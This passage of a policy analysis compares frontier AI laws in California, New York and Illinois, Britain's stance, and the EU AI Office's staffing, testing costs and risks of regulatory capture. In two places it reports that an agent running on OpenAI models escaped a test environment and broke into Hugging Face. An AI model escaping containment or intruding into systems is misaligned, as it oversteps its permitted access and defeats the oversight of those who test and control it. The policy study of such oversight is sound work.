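None of this research concerned AI. The city trials are most relevant to a body such as CAISI, the federal testing unit, when it decides whether to keep using a new test after a pilot. They are less relevant to legislatures, because the cities had cleared the legal and political obstacles before each trial began. A legislature considering a frontier AI law faces organised opposition as well as inertia.

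A binding federal rule for frontier models would be one of the contested, expensive rules Pierce describes. But no statute had given the federal government the power to write such a rule, so ossification does not explain why it relied on agreements and pledges in 2026.

Existing AI practices are also very new. The first frontier safety framework appeared in 2023, so officials have had little time to grow attached to them. But models change quickly and a practice can go out of date within a year or two, so a small delay in replacing it does more harm than the same delay in replacing a letter about traffic fines.

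### California from SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener led two attempts to regulate frontier developers in California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, a year later. The full texts are in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

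| Duty | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Did large developers already do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write it, follow it and publish a redacted copy | Much the same | Yes |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Test before release and keep records that let others repeat the tests | Describe the approach and publish a summary of the results | Mostly |
| Security of model weights | Take reasonable precautions, including against sophisticated attackers | Describe the precautions and carry them out | Largely, with varying strength |
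| Incident reports to the state | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury | Not as a standard commitment |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on serious safety risks | Anthropic had recommended it to legislators |
| Yearly outside audit | From 2026 | Dropped | Rarely |
| Ability to shut down every copy the developer controls | Before training begins | Dropped | Not as a standard commitment |
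| No release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Required | Dropped | Only by their own criteria |

SB 1047 would also have placed duties on companies that rent out large computing clusters. SB 53 does not mention them.

The dropped duties would mostly have let outsiders judge a developer's work. An auditor would have checked compliance, and a court could have decided whether a risk was unreasonable. Under SB 53, developers mainly have to say what they do and then do it. The Legislature acknowledged in a formal finding that it was copying an existing practice. It wrote that major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

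The new law requires a large developer to follow its published framework and bars it from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. The developer can still weaken the framework at any time, as long as it publishes any materially changed version and its reasons within 30 days. Because it can be fined for breaking its commitments, a cautious lawyer may advise it to commit to less.

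#### How the second bill shrank

An earlier version of SB 53 was stronger. After the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection first approved the bill by 10 votes to 0, legislators amended it to meet opponents' concerns. The committee's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis for its hearing on 11 September 2025, lists these amendments.

 

In these amendments, legislators:

- removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030;
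- raised the revenue at which the full duties apply from $100 million to $500 million;
- cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million;
- replaced the Attorney General's power to change who is covered with a yearly report to the Legislature; and
- limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

Anthropic supported the bill. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it, and three other business groups, including TechNet, opposed it unless legislators amended it further.

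The fines were much lower than those in SB 1047. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2024), that bill allowed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

#### Whom the "industry-consensus" clause obliges

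SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they approach incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". This requirement applies only to developers above both the law's computing threshold and its revenue threshold, counting affiliates' revenue, and it does not require California to adopt anything the industry agrees on.

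The law does not define consensus or name a body that can declare it. A developer could probably comply by explaining that it considered a common practice and rejected it.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes. The amended act no longer requires outside evaluation or includes whistleblower protections. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, attributes the loss of the evaluation requirement to months of negotiation with heavy industry influence.

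Other amendments brought the act closer to California's law, SB 53. New York adopted the $500 million revenue test and added loss of control to its list of risks. It also dropped a special category for distilled models, which developers train on the output of larger ones. CSIS thought this change sensible, because developers may find other ways to make small models dangerous. By then SB 53 was an existing practice, and copying it meant developers didn't have to work to two sets of definitions. New York kept its shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

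Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require a yearly independent audit. The audits start in January 2028. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

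A legislature can add a duty that few companies already perform, as Illinois did with its audit requirement, but conditions there were favourable. Anthropic and OpenAI did not join the technology lobby in fighting the bill, and California and New York had already settled most of its other provisions. The audit also relies on an existing document, because the auditor checks whether the company follows its own framework, as in the federal FRONTIER Act's yearly audit.

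Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard, because developers offer the same models everywhere. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market. A fourth state now has a strong practical reason to copy the laws, whether or not the duties they impose work.

### Did legislators simply follow the evidence?

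Another explanation is that legislators kept the duties supported by evidence. The California Report, which SB 53 was meant to implement, had recommended transparency and incident reporting. Duties to disclose are also less burdensome than a ban on release, so they need less evidence to justify them.

Legislators kept incident reporting partly because it had a long record in aviation, even though it was not a standard commitment among AI developers. Nobody had comparable experience with shutting down a frontier model, so legislators had a defensible reason to leave out the shutdown duty.

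But the evidence behind safety frameworks mostly shows that companies can write them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found only limited evidence that current risk management works in practice. The committee's analysis also attributes the legislators' cuts to opposition and cites no new findings against audits.

Newsom's veto message is further evidence against the explanation. He objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a "false sense of security" about smaller ones. SB 53 kept the same computing threshold and applied its main duties only to high-revenue companies. The Legislature acknowledged that smaller models might become dangerous, but left them to future legislation. SB 53 therefore did more to meet the industry's objections than the governor's.

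Existing practice came partly from outside the industry. CSIS describes a "coevolution" in which the same companies, academics and campaigners influenced company policies, state bills and the EU's Code at about the same time. Governments had asked for published frameworks at the Seoul summit in 2024, so when California copied those frameworks a year later, it was partly adopting an earlier government request.

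### Britain puts principles before a bill

Britain has kept its existing arrangement by postponing an AI law. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use.

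Britain has good reason to seek an international compact before legislating, because most frontier developers are based abroad and a British law that conflicted with its partners' rules could be costly and hard to enforce. But G20 members disagree widely about AI, and until they agree, Britain is left with voluntary testing. The government could set a date after which it will legislate even without a compact, to show that it is doing more than postponing the decision.

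### Signs that a practice is out of date

A threshold is probably outdated if it covers older models but not current ones. The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's rescinded 2023 order, but state legislators still use it. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above it in May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. None was among the most capable models by then. The list is probably incomplete because developers often keep their computing figures secret, but that secrecy is also a problem for a legal threshold.

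Another warning sign is that nobody has to report some serious events. Under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Kodama and Chen note that signatories of the EU Code must report the theft of weights within five days. When an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, SB 53 probably did not require a report unless someone was hurt or the agent had deceived OpenAI in a way that greatly increased the danger.

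A test also stops helping regulators tell new models apart if every model passes it or every model fails. If the companies that invented a practice have stopped using it, regulators should find out why before requiring it of others.

### Review dates, expiry clauses and moving standards

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to report every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether to update three definitions: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department can only recommend changes, which the Legislature would have to enact. It does not have to review the definition of an incident or assess whether published frameworks reduce risk. A better review would cover the law's duties and require a public answer to each recommendation.

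A rule normally stays in force if no one acts, but a rule with an expiry clause ends unless it is renewed. Saxena reports that a draft federal package would block state laws on how companies build AI models, and that the block would end after three years unless Congress renewed it. The choice of what expires matters a great deal if Congress is as slow to act as it was on the issues Baumgartner studied. If the whole duty to test had an expiry date, opponents could end it by delaying a vote. It is safer to put the date on a particular test or threshold and keep the duty in force while officials choose a replacement.

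A duty can also refer to the state of the art, as the EU Code does. Suppose one developer finds a much better way to detect stolen weights and five others do not use it. The others may have to catch up under the Code because the state of the art has improved, but they would have nothing new to describe under SB 53, since industry consensus has not changed. However, companies can argue for years about what the state of the art is unless the regulator regularly publishes its own view.

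SB 53 also lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's own, but only if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. The office must withdraw its acceptance if the federal standard stops meeting that condition. Other laws could let a regulator adopt an industry test on the same terms, requiring it to state in advance what the test must achieve and to drop the test when it no longer does so.

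New tests also need support to continue after a pilot. The city trials suggest that a regulator should decide before the pilot starts who will run the test afterwards and which existing report or inspection will include it. SB 53 similarly lets developers disclose the required information in the system cards they already publish with new models.

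## How shortages of staff, money and time make regulators depend on industry

To replace an outdated test, a regulator needs people who can build a better one and computers to run it on. In 2026 the EU's AI Office had the strongest legal powers over frontier developers but fewer technical staff than the UK AI Security Institute, which cannot compel developers to do anything.

### Staff, money and powers in 2026

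| Body | Staff | Money | Can it compel developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office, safety unit | About 40 | €9.08 million for outside technical help, on top of salaries | Yes |
| CAISI | Some of the 93 positions for all of NIST's AI work | $11.0 million in fiscal 2026; $28.0 million requested for 2027 | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | No |

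Counts of staff in the AI Office's safety unit vary slightly. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible Commission vice-president, told a member of the European Parliament that the unit had over 40 of the Office's more than 140 staff (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a figure of 36 in late July. *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (Politis) reported that the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance had 71 staff between them.

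The Commission wants about 40 more people for enforcement during 2027. Its call for applicants, the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), makes the posts subject to the budget. The first contract lasts one year, with extensions up to six. Applicants must be EU citizens, which excludes many people who have tested models for American developers or the British institute. Some of the posts are for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff. If the Commission fills them all and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

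Senior posts have also stayed empty for long periods. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office still had no head of the safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's post had closed. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, was the adviser by the time enforcement began in August 2026.

More staff would not close every gap in the Office's powers. When OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, it was unclear whether the AI Act covered the incident, because the Act generally exempts testing before release. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times investigation for this point. The investigation also found that staffing and budget limits had hampered enforcement.

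CAISI's budget is small, though sources differ on the amount. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives $11.0 million for 2026, while the House members' *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) gives $10 million. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the operating budget at $15 million. These figures probably cover different spending. IFP estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year for the tasks in the government's AI Action Plan. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

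The administration's 2027 request would more than double CAISI's budget and add 34 positions to NIST's AI work. But NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* proposes cutting biotechnology research by $20.4 million and cybersecurity and privacy work by $4.5 million. CAISI borrows evaluators from across government, so these cuts could leave it with fewer experts to borrow.

Britain's AI Security Institute is much better funded, and some of its leaders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million but did not say how many years it must cover.

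Comparable figures for the American states are hard to find, because the states have given most of the work to agencies with many other duties. California has developers send their reports to its Office of Emergency Services, which also handles wildfires and earthquakes. These agencies mainly have to read what developers send them. Illinois will rely on private auditors from 2028.

### What one serious evaluation costs

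METR's review of how fast Anthropic was improving its models took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, or roughly 28 weeks of one person's work. It covered one question at one company that cooperated. The EU Code suggests giving outside evaluators at least 20 business days with a model, and doing the same amount of work in 20 days would take about seven people.

The computing needed to test a model can cost more than people expect. Testers measure it in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In the AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability*, testers raised the limit on tokens and found that about 8% of the institute's narrow hacking tasks could be solved only with 10 million or more. Some took 50 million. In one exercise, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million.

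The token limit also changes how dangerous a model appears. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours, and with 50 million they had the same chance on tasks that take about 14 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, found that fixed limits can increasingly understate what newer models can do. On a health benchmark, however, every model stopped improving within its usual limit.

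A rough calculation shows what this does to a budget. Suppose a hacking evaluation has 78 tasks, the evaluator makes ten attempts at each, and a million tokens cost $5. The most it could cost is:

- with a limit of 2.5 million tokens: 78 × 10 × 2.5 × $5 = $9,750
- with a limit of 50 million tokens: 78 × 10 × 50 × $5 = $195,000

If tests for three other risks cost as much, testing one model would cost $780,000 and testing 24 would cost $18.7 million, more than CAISI's 2026 budget. The actual cost would be lower, because attempts end early when they succeed and developers often let evaluators use their models for free. But an evaluator that cannot pay the full price needs the developer's consent to run the expensive tests, which are the most likely to reveal a danger.

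### How many models a small team can examine

Suppose a regulator has 36 staff, like the AI Office's safety unit in July, and 30 days to examine each model before release. The 30 days come from the American order of June 2026, as the AI Act sets no such window. The other assumptions are invented:

- Developers release 24 frontier models a year, two in each of twelve 30-day windows.
- Half the staff, 18 people, run evaluations. The rest handle legal work, incidents and management.
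- A full examination covers four risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Each risk takes three people the whole window, so a model needs twelve.
- Leave, training and building new tests use up two windows a year.

In each of the ten remaining windows, twelve evaluators can examine one model for all four risks while the other six examine the second model for two. Over a year, the team examines 10 models fully and 10 for half the risks. For the other 4, it has only the developers' own tests. Counting each risk in each model as one case, the team checks 60 of 96 cases and leaves 36 to the developers.

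The result depends heavily on the number of evaluators:

| Evaluators | Models examined fully | Models examined by half | Developer's tests only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 0 | 14 |
| 18 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 24 | 20 | 0 | 4 |

Six more evaluators would double the number of full examinations. But the table is based on evenly spaced releases. If developers released four models in every other window and none in between, 24 evaluators could fully examine only 10 models a year instead of 20, and would be idle half the time.

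These assumptions may be generous. Britain's AI Security Institute, a much larger organisation, studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, or about 15 a year, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

A regulator can still check some of the work it leaves to developers. Suppose a developer submits 50 test results, of which 5 are badly wrong, and the regulator repeats 10 chosen at random. The regulator has about a 69% chance of picking at least one of the bad results. The developer must not know in advance which tests the regulator will repeat, and the regulator must give the model enough computing power to reproduce a high score.

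### What a stretched regulator accepts

A regulator short of staff, money and time has a real reason to adopt a method that is ready to use. For example, developers might offer the team of 18 a finished hacking test with software, scoring rules and instructions, while a university offers a more accurate method that four engineers would need six months to turn into a working test. That work would take 24 person-months, as much as two full examinations. The regulator may reasonably choose the developers' test, even if officials have no attachment to existing practice and believe the university's method is better.

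Regulators short of staff, money and time also tend to favour evidence they don't have to reproduce. They can use a developer's polished report immediately, whereas a raw result from a small research group may need weeks of checking. Repeating a developer's test on a smaller budget can also mislead. If the developer used 50 million tokens per task and the regulator can afford only 2.5 million, the regulator's test will make the model look less capable than the developer knows it is.

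Regulators also favour organisations that can do the checking for them. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* lists six lots in the AI Office's tender for technical help, five of them covering particular risks, such as cyber offence and loss of control. FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, leads the consortium for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. This gives the Office expertise that does not come from a developer. But when the same contractor describes the threat, writes the test and runs it, a mistake in describing the threat can carry through to the test and its results unless someone at the Office can spot it.

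Gardhouse and colleagues expect AI agents to worsen these shortages, because overseeing agents takes deep technical expertise and expensive institutions that governments already struggle to provide.

### How late standards postponed the EU's duties

The EU's rules for high-risk AI, such as recruitment software, depend on standards written through a slow formal process. In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write these standards by the end of April 2025. Their joint committee, JTC 21, delivered its first harmonised standard about 18 months late.

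The committee's members, many of them volunteers with other jobs, had to turn broad legal duties about matters such as human oversight and fundamental rights into technical requirements, and national bodies had to agree on the text. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the work by letting small groups finish the most delayed drafts and by allowing publication without a final vote if an earlier one had gone well. These changes saved time but reduced the broad participation that makes such standards legitimate.

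In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties until as late as December 2027, depending on whether standards and other support were ready. This would have given companies with experts on the committee a reason to work slowly, since a late standard could have delayed the duties. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, less than five weeks before most of the duties were due to start.

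The delay was 16 months for uses listed in the Act and a year for AI in regulated products. Companies gained little from preparing on time, since those that had waited were given longer. According to Help Net Security, the same package banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The ban, which did not have to wait for a technical standard, applies from 2 December 2026.

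The delay did not apply to the duties for frontier models, because developers already had the Code of Practice to follow. A regulator that relies on a formal committee should therefore prepare a fallback text before the deadline passes. If it waits until afterwards, the quickest text to adopt will probably be one that companies have already written.

### When reliance becomes capture

People often call a regulator captured when it agrees with industry. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss set a much more demanding test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Regulation is captured if the industry's own intent and action repeatedly direct it away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest. Someone who alleges capture must therefore:

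1. explain what the public interest required, in a way that others can dispute;
2. show that the policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted; and
3. show that the industry meant to cause this change and acted in a way that plausibly did.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where a distorted rule still does more good than harm. A weakly captured rule needs correcting, but repealing it could make the public worse off.

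Tran and colleagues cite Carpenter's warning that a match between a rule and one group's wishes is not enough to prove capture. On this view, a regulator that adopts a poor standard because nobody had time to check it has not been captured, unless the industry deliberately took advantage. The public may suffer just as much harm, but more staff might have prevented it where ethics rules would not.

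#### Control through information

The law professor Wendy Wagner uses the term "information capture" for cases where well-resourced participants gain control over an agency's decision by submitting large amounts of technical information. This influence depends on the agency's limited time. US agencies must answer significant comments, and the law does little to discourage anyone from sending too many. Groups with few staff cannot keep up, which leaves the debate mostly to companies and the agency.

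Public comments on AI do not clearly show this pattern, since businesses cite fewer sources than most other groups. In frontier AI, a developer can also gain influence by withholding information, for example by letting a reviewer see its data but not publish most of it. A small agency is vulnerable to both tactics because it needs staff to read long submissions and to notice what they leave out.

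#### What AI policy experts reported

Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), a study of industry influence in the United States. The experts most often mentioned six channels:

| Channel | How it works | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies influence which problems officials think about | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies lobby for or against particular policies | 13 |
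| Academic capture | Company money and resources influence research | 10 |
| Information management | Companies control what officials know | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Officials defer to prestigious companies and people | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence news coverage | 7 |

The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favour some goals at the expense of others. Agenda-setting came first among the channels of capture and is also the hardest to detect in public records. If officials spend a year discussing one danger because companies keep raising it, the drafts and comments will not show which other dangers went undiscussed.

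The study shows how experts think influence works. It does not measure how often each channel changed a policy, and 17 interviews are too few to give the exact ranking much weight. The interviews also predate the events of 2025 and 2026.

#### Four checks on a suspicious decision

An outsider who suspects capture can start by comparing drafts to see what changed after companies objected, then check whether the regulator received evidence against the change and never answered it. The outsider can also ask who gains, since a change that saves every developer the same paperwork is less suspicious than one that helps three large firms and burdens their rivals. Another question is whether the regulator could have refused. A regulator with no test of its own, no other source of data and a deadline next week has little choice but to accept the change, even if nobody has put pressure on it.

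The EU Code's drafters narrowed the duty to assess discrimination risks after Google and Microsoft asked them to make it optional. They did not have to publish a reason, so nobody can tell how they answered the case for keeping the duty. The change benefited developers, who had one less risk to assess. The drafters could have refused the companies' request, as they did on manipulation.

These facts are good evidence of influence, but they do not meet Carpenter and Moss's test. A critic would still have to show that the public needed this duty in the Code even though other EU laws prohibit discrimination. The Code as a whole also did not repeatedly shift in the companies' favor, since it made outside evaluation the default, which they opposed.

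### Ways to add capacity, and their risks

The most direct remedy is to make developers pay a compulsory fee for their own supervision. If six developers shared IFP's estimate of $84 million equally, each would pay $14 million. That would be 2.8% of revenue for a company earning $500 million a year, but only 0.03% for one earning $50 billion, so the fee should rise with revenue. The EU already charges the largest online platforms such a fee under the Digital Services Act. In 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its method in the wrong kind of legal act. The court left the fees in place while the Commission corrected this. A regulator funded by a few companies could lose much of its income if one left the market, so it may hesitate to impose a ban that would make a company leave.

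Free services are a riskier form of industry funding than a fee, because the company can withdraw them. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats and does not regulate developers, so the arrangement may suit it. The same arrangement would be a poor choice for a body that has to judge those two companies' products.

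Secondments can bring in skills within weeks. An engineer on loan from a developer for a year knows how companies run their tests and where they take shortcuts. But the engineer expects to return to the developer, and may see rivals' secrets while at the agency. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors in either direction. An agency could apply the same rule to its own staff, though too long a period would deter the experts it needs. Borrowing people from other public agencies, as CAISI does, avoids the commercial conflict of interest, but those agencies can call their staff back in an emergency.

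Governments can also share the work of testing. In the worked example, a regulator with 18 evaluators could fully examine one model and do half the work on another in each window. Two such regulators could fully examine three models if they pooled their staff. Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on advanced AI safety in June 2026, and the AI Security Institute is sharing its methods for measuring computing with partners abroad. But every country may then rely on the same flawed test. A government may also stop sharing results when relations worsen or it considers them secret, so each partner should keep enough staff to repeat at least some of the work.

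Licensed private verifiers, as in the FRONTIER Act, could provide far more staff than a public agency can hire. The agency would do less testing but would have to check the verifiers. If it lacks the staff for that, developers can choose the most lenient verifier without anyone noticing. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to prevent this, and want researchers to explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

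Paying public-interest groups to take part would address a different shortage, the lack of staff that put many of them at a disadvantage during the drafting of the EU Code. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding and better access to policymaking for civil society. A government choosing which groups to fund may favour polite ones, and groups that depend on the grants may soften their criticism. An independent panel could award the money for several years at a time and require each group to publish its evidence. These groups also have their own agendas, so the regulator would need to check their claims as carefully as a developer's, which also takes staff.
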